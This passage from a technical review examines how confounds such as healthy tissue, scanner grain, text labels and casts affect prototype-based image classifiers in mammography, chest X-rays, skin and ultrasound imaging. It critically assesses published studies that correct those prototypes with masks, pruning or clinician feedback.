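They started with an ordinary ProtoPNet that classified the margin (edge) of a lesion. Some of its prototypes for spiculated margins, which have thin spikes radiating outwards, showed only healthy tissue. This revealed that the network was using similarity to that tissue as evidence of spikes. A radiologist on the team then marked the 30 training images, rather than the prototypes, for a new round of training, circling the most prominent features of each margin and tracing the rest with a line.

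### From the edge of a lesion to a diagnosis

The data were 1,136 mammogram images from 484 patients at Duke University's hospitals. Barnett and colleagues left out 579 lesions with obscured margins, which are a poor guide to whether a lesion is cancer, and 41 of a type too rare to learn. That left 171 circumscribed (sharp-edged) lesions, 220 indistinct (blurry-edged) ones and 125 spiculated ones. They kept 78 of these images for testing, all from patients not in the training data.

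IAIA-BL makes its prediction in two stages. It first uses its prototypes to give each lesion a score for each type of margin. A second layer then combines the three scores:

malignancy score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

probability of cancer = σ((malignancy score − 155) / 100)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lesion scores −10 for circumscribed, −5 for indistinct and 15 for spiculated. Its malignancy score is 160 + 50 + 90 = 300, which gives a probability of 0.81. If the circumscribed and spiculated scores swap, the malignancy score is −250 and the probability falls to 0.02.

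Barnett and colleagues trained the second layer last and left the rest of the network fixed, so the cancer labels couldn't influence the prototypes. A confound can therefore affect the cancer prediction only by changing one of the margin scores.

This restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. IAIA-BL reached an AUROC of 0.84 for cancer (95% interval 0.74 to 0.94), compared with 0.87 (0.82 to 0.93) for VGG-16, an ordinary network trained directly on the cancer labels. Radiologists reached 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97), although they don't normally estimate probabilities and were using consumer-grade monitors.

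The network began with 15 prototypes, five for each type of margin. Barnett and colleagues pruned four because they duplicated others, and the AUROC for margins fell only from 0.955 to 0.951. Since the four were duplicates, the result doesn't show what effect removing a confounded prototype would have.

### What the masks changed

IAIA-BL classified 83% of the test margins correctly (75% to 92%). The table compares it with an ordinary ProtoPNet and with VGG-16. VGG-16 has no prototypes, so its activation precision is based on heatmaps from GradCAM, a separate method applied to a trained network. The brackets give 95% intervals.

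| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 with GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for margin type | 0.951 (0.905 to 0.996) | 0.911 (0.848 to 0.974) | 0.947 (0.898 to 0.996) |
| Activation precision, whole lesion | 0.94 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.51 (0.34 to 0.68) | 0.45 (0.37 to 0.54) |
| Activation precision, marked margin only | 0.41 (0.39 to 0.45) | 0.24 (0.17 to 0.31) | 0.21 (0.05 to 0.43) |

A newer version of GradCAM gave VGG-16 slightly higher precision, 0.53 for the lesion and 0.24 for the margin.

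IAIA-BL's prototypes clearly moved onto the lesions, but they were much less accurate in locating the part of the lesion that mattered. Of their most activated pixels, 59% were still outside the margin the radiologist had marked.

The comparison with ProtoPNet doesn't show how much of this came from the masks, because IAIA-BL also scores images differently. ProtoPNet keeps only a prototype's best match, while IAIA-BL averages the nine best matches among the 196 positions in its grid. Barnett and colleagues credit the averaging for the higher AUROC.

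An experiment in their appendix better isolates the effect of the mask loss. They trained versions of IAIA-BL with this loss weighted at 0, 0.001 and 0.002, and tested them on validation images. Without the loss, activation precision was lower but AUROC was still among the highest. Raising the weight from 0.001 to 0.002 lowered AUROC. They say in the main text that the masks improve both performance and explanations, but this experiment supports only the claim about explanations.

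It also doesn't isolate the effect of the 30 detailed masks, because setting the weight to zero removes the penalty for activation outside the lesion rectangles as well. The rectangles alone might account for most of the gain in precision at the level of the whole lesion.

The unchanged AUROC has two possible explanations. The network without masks may have gained little from the healthy tissue, even though its prototypes responded to it. Or the tissue may have been a useful shortcut on Duke's images, and the masks made the network replace it with equally useful evidence from the lesion. The validation images can't be used to distinguish between them, because they came from the same hospital and would share its confounds.

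### What a mask can and cannot exclude

A mask works best against a confound confined to one place outside the lesion, such as a text label or a patch of healthy tissue. Even then, the mask does not fully exclude the confound, because a feature vector also depends on pixels outside the patch it seems to represent. In IAIA-BL, each position in the 14 by 14 grid seems to represent a square of 16 by 16 pixels, but with the VGG-16 layers used as the backbone, its vector can depend on an area of up to 196 by 196 pixels. Near the centre of the image, that area is about three quarters of the image, although the nearest pixels usually have the most influence.

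Other confounds occur both inside and outside the lesion. Each make of scanner has its own grain and contrast, which affect every pixel. Dense breast tissue, which Barnett and colleagues mention as a possible clue to the patient's age, can overlap the lesion because a mammogram flattens the breast into a single image. If most spiculated lesions in the training data came from one make of scanner, a prototype could respond to that scanner's grain within the lesion and still have an activation precision of 1.

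The part of the loss that applies to other classes would offer some protection by penalising this prototype for matching the same grain in a circumscribed lesion. But this protection weakens as the scanner becomes more strongly correlated with margin type, because there are fewer images of circumscribed lesions with that grain.

Cropping out the area around a lesion would be a stricter form of masking, but it can also remove valid evidence. In a preliminary test on a public dataset, Barnett and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.80 for spiculated margins when they included 100 extra pixels on each side of the lesion, and 0.64 without them. They suggest that the tight crops cut off part of the margin. Some of the difference could also have come from confounds in the extra tissue.

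A confound inside the lesion requires changes to the data. For example, if a few images have a visible mark within the lesion, researchers can remove those images before training. They can't do this for scanner grain because it is in every image.

### Images from other institutions

A confound that comes from one hospital's equipment or procedures should not help a model classify images from elsewhere. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested the trained IAIA-BL on 103 images from Emory University and 425 from iCAD, a vendor of cancer-detection software. They also retrained VGG-16 to fix a bug in the original comparison.

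| | Duke | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin AUROC, IAIA-BL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Margin AUROC, ProtoPNet | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Margin AUROC, VGG-16 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Activation precision on the lesion, IAIA-BL | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Activation precision on the lesion, ProtoPNet | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

The iCAD figures cover only spiculated margins, the one type that iCAD had labelled. At Emory, IAIA-BL's AUROC for indistinct margins was 0.50, no better than chance.

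IAIA-BL's prototypes stayed on the lesion at both sites, but its margin predictions became much worse. Moffett and colleagues conclude that focusing on the lesion doesn't make a network robust to a change of hospital. They also argue that background confounding can't explain the worse predictions, because activation precision stayed high.

That second conclusion is too strong. Activation precision can't detect information that the backbone has brought in from the surroundings. It also depends on how tightly the rectangles fit, and Moffett and colleagues found that Emory's were looser. Suppose a lesion is 200 pixels wide and the image includes 100 extra pixels on each side of the rectangle. A heatmap scattered at random would score 0.25 with a tight rectangle and 0.36 with a rectangle 300 pixels wide.

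Scanners are another possible cause. Of the 78 test images from Duke, 63 came from GE machines and 15 from Hologic machines. All of Emory's images came from Hologic machines, and Emory had processed them with different software. IAIA-BL may have relied on some feature of Duke's images that was present inside the lesions, or it may have learned valid features that look different on other equipment.

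The labelling also differed, with one radiologist labelling all the margins at Duke, for both training and testing, and several labelling them at Emory. Radiologists often disagree about margins. Earlier studies measured their agreement at 0.48 to 0.65 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. IAIA-BL's agreement with the Duke radiologist was 0.74, so it may have learned that radiologist's habits as well as the appearance of the lesions. If so, even a network free of confounds would score lower against other radiologists' labels.

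The cancer labels are more reliable because they come from biopsies. On these labels, IAIA-BL's AUROC fell from 0.84 at Duke to 0.74 at Emory, while ProtoPNet's fell from 0.88 to 0.69. This is the study's best evidence that masks reduce the drop in performance between sites, but it is weak because the intervals overlap and the two networks also differ in how they score images. VGG-16, which had no masks, fell least, from 0.88 to 0.80. The iCAD images were unsuitable for this comparison because only two of the 449 lesions were benign.

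A more direct test would process the same Duke images in the style of another scanner and measure how much the margin scores change. The lesions and their labels would stay the same, so any change in the scores would come from the look of the images.

The study suggests that the guidance on where to look carries over to new images and takes little expert work. Moffett and colleagues count only 15 finely annotated images, whereas *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) gives the number as 30.

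### Sharper prototypes

IAIA-BL's prototypes often covered a whole lesion, so the radiologist still had to work out which part of the margin mattered. In *FPN-IAIA-BL*, Yang, Kishore and colleagues (2024) tried to make the prototypes more precise by comparing them with feature grids at several scales, from 14 by 14 positions to 56 by 56. They also adjusted the mask loss so that its rewards and penalties can differ for each pair of classes, and added a class for images of tissue without lesions.

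The extra "no lesion" class should help against confounds. If a prototype for spiculated margins responds to healthy tissue, it will now also respond to images in this class, and the ordinary training losses will push it away from such tissue.

The team's radiologists found the prototypes for circumscribed and spiculated margins convincing, but those for indistinct margins often responded outside the lesion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because healthy tissue also contains soft boundaries. If so, the prototype is detecting the right kind of feature in the wrong place, which is hard to correct with a mask. Average AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.95 for IAIA-BL. The team attributes the lower score to using a larger network, which is harder to train.

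The network may also use just as much of the image when its heatmap is sharper. It builds each fine grid by enlarging the next coarser one and adding it to the finer features, so a vector that seems to represent a tiny piece of the margin still includes information from a much wider area.

### How many prototypes would need correcting

Without masks, a radiologist would have a lot to correct. In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of prototype network to classify whole mammograms as benign or malignant. One was BRAIxProtoPNet++, a ProtoPNet that also learns from an ordinary network trained alongside it. They checked the prototypes against the abnormalities marked in a public dataset. The figures are averages over three training runs.

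| | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes with non-zero weights | 400 | 400 | 90 |
| Share that were relevant | 36% | 30% | 28% |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Most of the prototypes were irrelevant, but this was hard to tell from the accuracy figures, since the best ordinary networks reached 0.80. In one run of PIP-Net, 16 of 48 prototypes were relevant, and in one run of BRAIxProtoPNet++, 135 of 400 were. The others showed normal tissue, the black background or the edge of the breast. ProtoPNet also had several near-copies of a prototype for the chest muscle.

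Pathak and colleagues counted a prototype as relevant if at least one of the ten training patches that activated it most contained the centre of an abnormality. This test was lenient, so even the relevant prototypes were mixed. In ProtoPNet, on average only 37% of a relevant prototype's ten patches showed its most common type of abnormality, either a mass or a calcium deposit. But the test was strict about location, since a patch on the edge of a large lesion could miss the centre and not count.

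An irrelevant prototype isn't necessarily a confound. Normal tissue may be reasonable evidence that a breast is healthy, and a prototype with a tiny weight does little harm. Pathak and colleagues didn't measure how much the irrelevant prototypes contributed to the predictions, or how the predictions changed without them. In one malignant case they examined, though, ProtoPNet's most strongly activated prototypes included black background and edges.

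These numbers make the methods that worked for birds hard to use here. Ten patches for each of 400 prototypes is 4,000 pictures. Lay users needed six seconds per picture to tell bird from background, and at that rate one pass would take almost seven hours. A radiologist would probably need longer per picture. Deleting every irrelevant prototype would also remove about two thirds of the network's evidence.

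### When radiologists disagree with the explanations

Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues (2025), in *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, asked two radiologists to score a smaller set of prototypes from 1 to 5, with 3 or more meaning acceptable. The prototypes came from a ProtoPNet trained on digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of slices.

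| Average score | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five benign prototypes | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Five malignant prototypes | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 22 matches between an image and a prototype | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Trust in 22 classifications, given the explanation | 2.9 | 2.2 |

The second radiologist found none of the malignant prototypes acceptable. One of the two radiologists said parts of the explanations didn't match the signs radiologists learn to read, and suggested that the computer was probably using a different range of greys.

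Berti and colleagues cropped every image to the smallest square containing the box marked around the lesion. This removed most of the background before training, so a mask around the lesion would have added little. The radiologists still rejected most of the malignant prototypes, possibly because the network failed to learn the signs of cancer rather than because of confounding. The data came from only 101 patients, and the network's AUROC was 0.66.

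An unfamiliar feature may also be valid. A radiologist can say that a prototype doesn't match the signs used in practice, but this doesn't show whether the feature would predict cancer at another hospital. People can separate a bird from the background without knowing anything about the species, but there is no such boundary inside a lesion. The two radiologists often gave different answers. One found 13 of the 22 explained classifications trustworthy, and the other found seven.

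Berti and colleagues didn't use the scores to correct the network. The scores have the same form as the ratings R3 learns from, but there are far fewer. Each radiologist rated ten prototypes and 22 matches, and even with 100 ratings, each averaged over six people, R3 lowered accuracy on birds.

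## Other medical images: chest X-rays, fractures, skin and ultrasound

A radiologist drew the masks for the mammography study. In several other medical studies, the researchers who built the correction method judged the prototypes themselves, which works only where a mistake is obvious without medical training. Other groups worked with a surgeon, a doctor or a medical student, or simulated a clinician's feedback.

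### COVID-19 and the edges of the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported systems that detected COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such systems relied on confounds instead of signs of disease and failed in new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues blamed the way researchers had collected the training images, which they said created a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts.

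Bontempelli and colleagues used the same collections to test ProtoPDebug, their method of marking forbidden patches. They trained on 7,390 negative and 250 positive X-rays from two sources. One source dates from 2017, before the disease existed, so all the positive images must have come from the other. Any difference between the sources, including the markings on the image and the position of the patient's arms, can therefore help predict the diagnosis.

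They simplified the task by comparing COVID-19 X-rays only with X-rays that showed no disease. This made confounds easier to spot, but a network could do well by separating sick lungs from healthy ones, without learning what distinguishes COVID-19 from other infections.

The network had two prototypes per class, but only one in each class responded to any image. The researchers gave the feedback themselves. They forbade only obvious mistakes, such as arms, elbows and areas outside the body, and left a future expert to decide which parts of the lungs matter. With a forgetting loss weight of 200 and only two classes, an exact match to a forbidden patch added a penalty of 1,840 to the loss, five times as much as in the experiment with coloured squares.

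The test set had 1,147 negative and 597 positive X-rays from two other collections. The table gives F1 scores with and without the remembering loss, which trains prototypes to match valid patches.

| Corrections so far | F1 with the remembering loss | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Two | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Three | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The score doubled, but 0.54 is still low. Bontempelli and colleagues don't say how they averaged F1 over the two classes here. For the coloured squares, they describe a macro average, the plain mean of the scores for each class. If they did the same for the X-rays, classifiers that ignore the image would score as follows.

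| Rule | F1 for positive images | F1 for negative images | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call every image positive | 0.51 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Call every image negative | 0 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Call a random 34% of images positive | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

On this reading, the uncorrected network did no better than one that labels every image positive. That fits the paper's breakdown of errors, in which the network predicted COVID-19 far too often. The corrected network was only slightly better than random guessing. For example, a network that correctly identifies half of the positive cases and 60% of the negative ones would score 0.54.

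If the scores refer to the positive class alone, the conclusion is much the same, because calling every image positive would then score 0.51.

The rise from 0.26 therefore doesn't show that the network learned to use the lungs. A network that labels nearly every image positive can improve its macro F1 by labeling more images negative, even if it picks them at random. AUROC would be a better measure because it depends on how the network ranks the images, not on the classification threshold.

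Without the remembering loss, the score was 0.40. A network would get the same score by calling every image negative, although other combinations of errors can also produce it. The forgetting loss may have pushed the prototypes off the confounds without the network learning useful features to replace them. This would not be surprising with only 250 positive images to learn from.

As in training, the positive and negative test images seem to come from different collections, so a confound could carry over. If hospitals in both countries tended to X-ray their sickest patients in bed, for example, the position of the arms could predict COVID-19 in the test images too. DeGrave and colleagues warn that, for this reason, good results on outside data can't rule out shortcuts. Positive and negative X-rays from the same hospital and the same machine would be a stricter test.

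Some confounds in these images aren't confined to a patch that a person could forbid. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut. If such a classifier can distinguish the positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. In COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, the positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast. Three collections that medical professionals put together didn't have these shortcuts.

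A prototype could respond to image sharpness in the middle of a lung, just as one could respond to scanner grain in a mammogram. A user who checks prototypes only for arms and elbows would accept it.

### Text, casts and coloured patches

In their medical study, Nauta and colleagues corrected PIP-Net more simply, by disabling unwanted prototypes. They trained it on two public collections and on hip and ankle X-rays from a Dutch hospital. All the test images came from the same sources as the training images.

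| Images | Test images | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 3,097 | 94.1% | 119 | Coloured calibration patches |
| Bone X-rays of several body parts | 3,197 | 82.1% | 75 | Rotated text |
| Hip X-rays | 1,864 | 94.0% | 99 | Text in the upper right corner |
| Ankle X-rays | 5,202 | 77.3% | 29 | Casts and splints |

These networks use few enough prototypes for a person to check them all. Ten patches for each of the 29 ankle prototypes make 290 pictures, compared with 4,000 for one of the mammography networks. A trauma surgeon from the hospital helped compare the hip and ankle prototypes with medical standards. Most were at medically relevant places, and one matched the site of a common type of ankle fracture.

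The bone X-rays show that whether a feature is a confound depends on the label. Most of the prototypes for "abnormal" showed metal, such as plates, screws and artificial shoulders. Metal is valid evidence in this collection because the labellers counted any hardware as abnormal. In a network meant to find new fractures, metal would be a confound, since it mostly shows that a doctor has already treated the patient. The rotated text, which the network used as evidence for "normal", is a confound for both tasks.

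The cast prototype counted as evidence for a fracture. X-rays with casts come from follow-up visits, which the researchers had meant to leave out. They suggest using the prototype to find these images and remove them from the data. Removing them does more than disabling the prototype, because no other prototype could then learn to detect casts. But the prototype also responded to a few images that showed only soft tissue, so someone would have to check the images before discarding them.

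Removing the skin lesion images that contain a coloured patch would discard half of the benign ones. Nauta and colleagues conclude that people can instead correct PIP-Net's reasoning directly, by disabling the prototypes that respond to confounds like this patch. Ordinary test accuracy is a poor measure of this correction, as the invented scores below show. Suppose a prototype on the coloured patch adds 4.5 points to "benign".

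| Image | Malignant score | Benign score before | Benign score after disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 1.0 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Benign, with patch, little other evidence | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Malignant, no patch | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Malignant, with a patch pasted in | 3.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 |

Only the last image benefits from the correction, and the test set contains no images like it, because none of the malignant lesions in the collection has a patch. If the prototype responds only to patches, disabling it doesn't affect any malignant test image and can only lower the benign scores. Accuracy on this test set can therefore only stay the same or fall, and a fall would not count against the correction.

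The experimenter has to paste patches onto malignant lesions to see the benefit. This matters for patients, since the dangerous error is to call a melanoma benign because of a sticker beside it. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of that error, because PIP-Net recognised 97.7% of the benign lesions but only 67.0% of the malignant ones, and a network that called every lesion benign would have been right 88.3% of the time.

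### The prototype that Proto-RSet would not remove

Donnelly and colleagues tried Proto-RSet on another collection of skin images, HAM10000, which has 11,720 pictures of seven types of lesion. They flagged ten of their network's 21 prototypes because each either lay outside the lesion or duplicated another. They describe this as refinement by non-experts, so no dermatologist judged which prototypes were valid.

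Proto-RSet removed nine of the ten, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%, a gain that would amount to six images in a test set of 1,000. As with the random removals, stable accuracy on images from the same collection is weak evidence about confounds, and some of the nine prototypes were only duplicates.

The tenth prototype also seemed confounded, but according to Proto-RSet, removing it would push the training loss above the limit. To check this, the researchers deleted it from the original network, computed a new set of last layers and repeated the other nine removals. Accuracy fell to 57.9%.

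Donnelly and colleagues present this as a success for the warning, but a strong confound, like the auklet's blue square, would cause the same drop. The table shows two invented networks that behave identically on images from the original collection.

| What the tenth prototype detects | Original collection, with it | Original collection, without it | Another clinic, with it | Another clinic, without it |
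|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid evidence | 71% | 58% | 68% | 56% |
| A confound | 71% | 58% | 50% | 57% |

In both networks, the prototype helps to predict the labels in the original collection, so performance there drops by 13 points when it is removed. The two networks can be told apart only on images from another clinic, where the confound no longer correlates with the label. Even on those images, the confounded network still performs poorly without the prototype, because it has little else to base its predictions on.

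A prototype outside the lesion can be valid. Sun damage in the surrounding skin may help with some diagnoses, and the feature vector at that position may also include information from the lesion next to it. A dermatologist could say whether the feature makes medical sense. The researchers could also test the prototype without new patients by pasting lesions of one type onto skin from photographs of another, much as Bontempelli and colleagues swapped the backgrounds of birds. If the predictions changed with the skin and not the lesion, the prototype would be a confound.

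Accuracy may also have fallen for a simpler reason. The network had 21 prototypes for seven types of lesion, an average of three each, and removing ten left 11. If the tenth prototype was the last one for its type, the network could no longer recognise that type at all, whatever the prototype showed. The paper doesn't give the accuracy after removing only the tenth prototype, which would help show how much of the loss was due to that prototype.

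The order of removal also matters, because the warning came after the researchers had removed nine prototypes. If they had started with the tenth, Proto-RSet might have allowed that removal and rejected a different one, so a user who cares most about one confound should remove it first.

### Limiting which patients can supply a prototype

Researchers can also use clinical knowledge before there are any prototypes to correct. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound*, built a ProtoPNet called MUP-Net that combines B-mode ultrasound, which shows tissue structure, with colour Doppler, which shows blood flow, and elastography, which shows stiffness.

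They used BI-RADS, the scale on which radiologists rate how suspicious a lesion looks, to restrict which lesions could supply prototypes. For B-mode and Doppler, benign prototypes could come only from lesions rated 3 or 4a, and malignant ones only from lesions rated 4c or 5, which excluded the borderline rating, 4b. For elastography, they allowed only 3 for benign and 5 for malignant, because the image is easily distorted if the operator presses too hard. At most 159 of the 1,152 lesions in the development data could supply an elastography prototype.

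No radiologist reviewed the prototypes one by one to correct the network. The rule substitutes for that review with little extra work, since the ratings already existed. It should keep out badly distorted images and cases that even experts find ambiguous. But because it selects patients rather than parts of an image, a prototype can still represent healthy tissue or shadows in the picture of an obvious cancer.

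Two other steps probably did more to remove confounds. The researchers erased text and instrument settings from every image before training, so no prototype could learn them. They also cropped the images around the lesion, and radiologists adjusted the outlines so that lesions filled a similar share of each crop.

MUP-Net reached an AUROC of 0.902 (95% interval 0.882 to 0.921) on 288 lesions from patients enrolled after those in the training data. Yan and colleagues compared it with ordinary networks and tried different numbers of prototypes, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the rating rule. Both hospitals used the same model of scanner, so the test couldn't show whether the network relied on the appearance of that scanner's images.

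Nine radiologists then classified 120 lesions, first alone and then with MUP-Net's prediction and prototypes. With this help, accuracy in telling benign from malignant lesions rose by about 7.5 percentage points for the three least experienced radiologists and 2.5 points for the three most experienced. The radiologists' judgements were not used to update the network.

In this study's questionnaire, most readers rejected the network's prediction when it was wrong but still agreed that the prototypes resembled the case. Radiologists can therefore find a comparison convincing even when it leads to a false conclusion. If asked to remove bad prototypes, they would probably have kept these.

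### Removing 14 prototypes out of 1,400

Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, did ask a doctor to review prototypes. Their network, CSR, gives each prototype the name of a medical finding, such as a nodule or an enlarged heart. It learns the findings from labels on whole images:

1. A first network learns to predict which findings are present, and produces a heatmap for each.
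2. For each finding in a training image, the program averages the image's feature vectors, giving more weight to those where the heatmap is strong.
3. It learns 100 prototypes per finding that lie close to these averages and far from those of other findings. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest average from a real image.
4. A last layer predicts the disease from the similarity scores, as in ProtoPNet.

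The network for tuberculosis X-rays covered 14 findings and had 1,400 prototypes. The doctor looked through the prototypes and discarded 14 that showed shortcuts or were otherwise irrelevant.

The researchers measured the effect with the pointing game. For each X-ray with tuberculosis, they took the prototype that contributed most to that diagnosis and found the point where it responded most strongly. The point counts as a hit if it lies inside the box that marks the disease.

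| Network | F1 score | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 89.3 to 94.1, depending on the number of prototypes | 8.8% |
| PIP-Net | 94.0 | 19.5% |
| CSR | 94.4 | 60.9% |
| CSR after the doctor's review | 94.0 | 79.5% |

The F1 scores are almost the same, but the hit rates differ by a factor of nine. A ProtoPNet can evidently classify these X-rays well even when its main evidence lies outside the diseased area.

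Discarding 1% of the prototypes raised the hit rate by 18.6 points. This is possible because the pointing game scores only the prototype with the largest contribution, and a few prototypes with large weights can rank first in many X-rays. The pointing game has an advantage over activation precision here because it takes the last-layer weights into account. But if a confounded prototype drops from the largest contribution to the second largest, a miss can turn into a hit even though the network still uses the confound.

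F1 fell by 0.4 points after the review. Huy and colleagues suggest that the original network scored slightly better because it used shortcuts. One would expect a fall if they are right, but this one is too small to confirm their explanation, and they didn't test the two networks on X-rays in which the shortcuts were missing or misleading.

### Correcting one patient at a time

CSR also lets a doctor correct the network while looking at a new X-ray. The doctor can reject a finding, which sets all its similarity scores to zero, or draw boxes on the image. The program leaves the similarities unchanged inside a box to focus on, sets them to zero inside a box to ignore, and multiplies them by 0.2 everywhere else.

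Suppose a prototype has a similarity of 0.8 to a text label and 0.5 to a lesion. The network keeps the highest value, so it would normally use the label. If the doctor draws a focus box around the lesion, the label's value drops to 0.16 and the network uses the lesion's 0.5 instead, even if the doctor hasn't noticed the label.

Huy and colleagues tried this with one medical student and one person without medical training. They asked for help only when the network's two most likely diagnoses differed in probability by less than 0.3. They also simulated a perfect user by using the dataset's boxes.

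| Who gave the feedback | Form of feedback | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 94.4 |
| Person without medical training | Boxes | 94.5 |
| Medical student | Boxes | 94.7 |
| Simulated perfect user | Boxes | 94.9 |
| Medical student | Rejected findings | 95.1 |
| Medical student | Both | 94.9 |

All the gains are below one point, and the paper gives no intervals for them. Even perfect boxes added only half a point, so boxes could not help much on this test set. Rejecting findings worked slightly better, but combining it with boxes did worse than rejecting findings alone, which suggests that the differences between the rows are mostly noise.

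Unlike the doctor's review of the prototypes, this feedback leaves the network unchanged, so someone has to make the same correction again if the next X-ray has the same text label. The program also requests feedback only when the network is unsure, so it can miss strong confounds, which tend to make a network confident.

### When the doctor and the network disagree

A misplaced box can make a prediction worse, because the network then focuses on the wrong evidence. *GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) extends CSR with a check for such mistakes. The doctor draws a box and names the finding in it. The program averages each finding's similarity over the box and warns the doctor if another finding scores more than 0.05 higher than the named one.

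Suppose a doctor draws a box around an area and labels it active tuberculosis. The average similarity inside the box is 0.30 for active tuberculosis and 0.42 for old, healed tuberculosis. The difference is 0.12, so the program gives a warning before it uses the box. If the similarity for healed tuberculosis were 0.33, the program would accept the box without a warning.

The check caught 85% of wrong annotations, but Khanbayov and colleagues simulated these annotations and did not test the check with clinicians. When they limited false alarms to a level that a clinic might tolerate, it caught far fewer mistakes.

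Khanbayov and colleagues also rebuilt CSR for comparison, and their results cast some doubt on the original ones. On X-rays from the same tuberculosis collection, their version had a hit rate of 7.7% and an F1 score of 0.71, compared with 60.9% and 0.94 in the paper by Huy and colleagues. The set-ups differed, for instance because Khanbayov and colleagues used three findings instead of 14 and a coarse grid of 7 by 7 positions, but a gap this large means that the hit rate depends heavily on details of training. They did not repeat the doctor's review, so the evidence for the rise from 60.9% to 79.5% comes from only one network and one doctor.

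GRAPE's check can also fail when the network has learned a confound, because it uses the network's own prototypes to check the doctor's feedback. If the prototypes for healed tuberculosis have learned the grain of one hospital's scanner, they will score highly in almost any box on that hospital's X-rays, and the program will warn the doctor about correct boxes. A doctor who trusts the warning will withdraw feedback that the network needed. The warnings could instead help reveal confounds if the program collected them and showed someone which prototypes kept causing them.

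## Can a confound survive after its prototypes are gone?

Because the last layer receives only similarity scores, a confound has to act through the prototypes. But people may not recognise it there, for any of three reasons:

- They may overlook a confounded prototype, or see it and not realise what it responds to.
- A prototype can look valid, for example because it highlights a wing, while its vector also encodes the water around the bird.
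- The confound can be a property of the whole image, such as a scanner's texture, which no patch shows as a separate object.

A user could then remove every prototype that looks wrong and still leave a network that uses the confound.

### Prototypes that nobody marks

In Donnelly and colleagues' study, even the participant who found every clearly confounded prototype left seven partly confounded ones in the network, and those showed bright squares. Natural confounds are harder to spot than these squares because the user has to guess why the network treats two patches as alike. *This looks like what?* notes that a match doesn't show whether it depends on shape, colour or texture. In one example from the review, a network gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to pairs of patches that people might not find similar at all.

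People and networks can differ greatly in what they treat as similar. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) reports two bird classifiers that still reached about 84% and 86% accuracy when their prototypes were pictures of cars. A prototype that shows brown feathers against brown branches is therefore weak evidence that the network matches the feathers. If the network matches the colour of the branches, a user who sees feathers will probably leave the prototype alone.

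### How a small patch can carry information from the whole image

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small neighbourhood of the layer below, usually 3 by 3 positions. A second layer combines 3 by 3 of those outputs, so each of its outputs depends on 5 by 5 pixels. The backbone also halves the width of the grid several times, and after each halving, a step to the next position covers twice as many pixels. The table shows this growth through VGG-19, one of the backbones used for ProtoPNet, on an image 224 pixels wide.

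| Grid after each halving | Width of the square a position seems to represent | Width of the area it can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| 112 by 112 | 2 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 56 by 56 | 4 pixels | 16 pixels |
| 28 by 28 | 8 pixels | 52 pixels |
| 14 by 14 | 16 pixels | 124 pixels |
| 7 by 7 | 32 pixels | 268 pixels |

By the last step, the area each position depends on is wider than the image. Part of that area falls outside the image for positions near the edge, so a position in VGG-19 depends on about 70% of the image on average. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) report in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that this was the lowest figure among the backbones they considered, and that for most of the others it was 100%. The display nevertheless draws a box around only the top 5% of the heatmap, which suggests that the rest of the image had no effect.

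The position of the box is also an assumption. Carmichael and colleagues point out that swapping the grid's rows and columns would break the link between the grid and the picture. Since the network keeps only each prototype's best match, its predictions would stay the same, but its heatmaps would highlight the wrong places.

Suppose a prototype comes from an albatross's wing over water, and its vector encodes both the wing and the water. The next table uses ProtoPNet's similarity formula with invented distances.

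| Wing in the photograph | Surroundings | Squared distance due to the wing | Squared distance due to the surroundings | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albatross | Water | 0.01 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Albatross | Land | 0.01 | 0.09 | 2.4 |
| Another species | Water | 0.09 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Another species | Land | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.9 |

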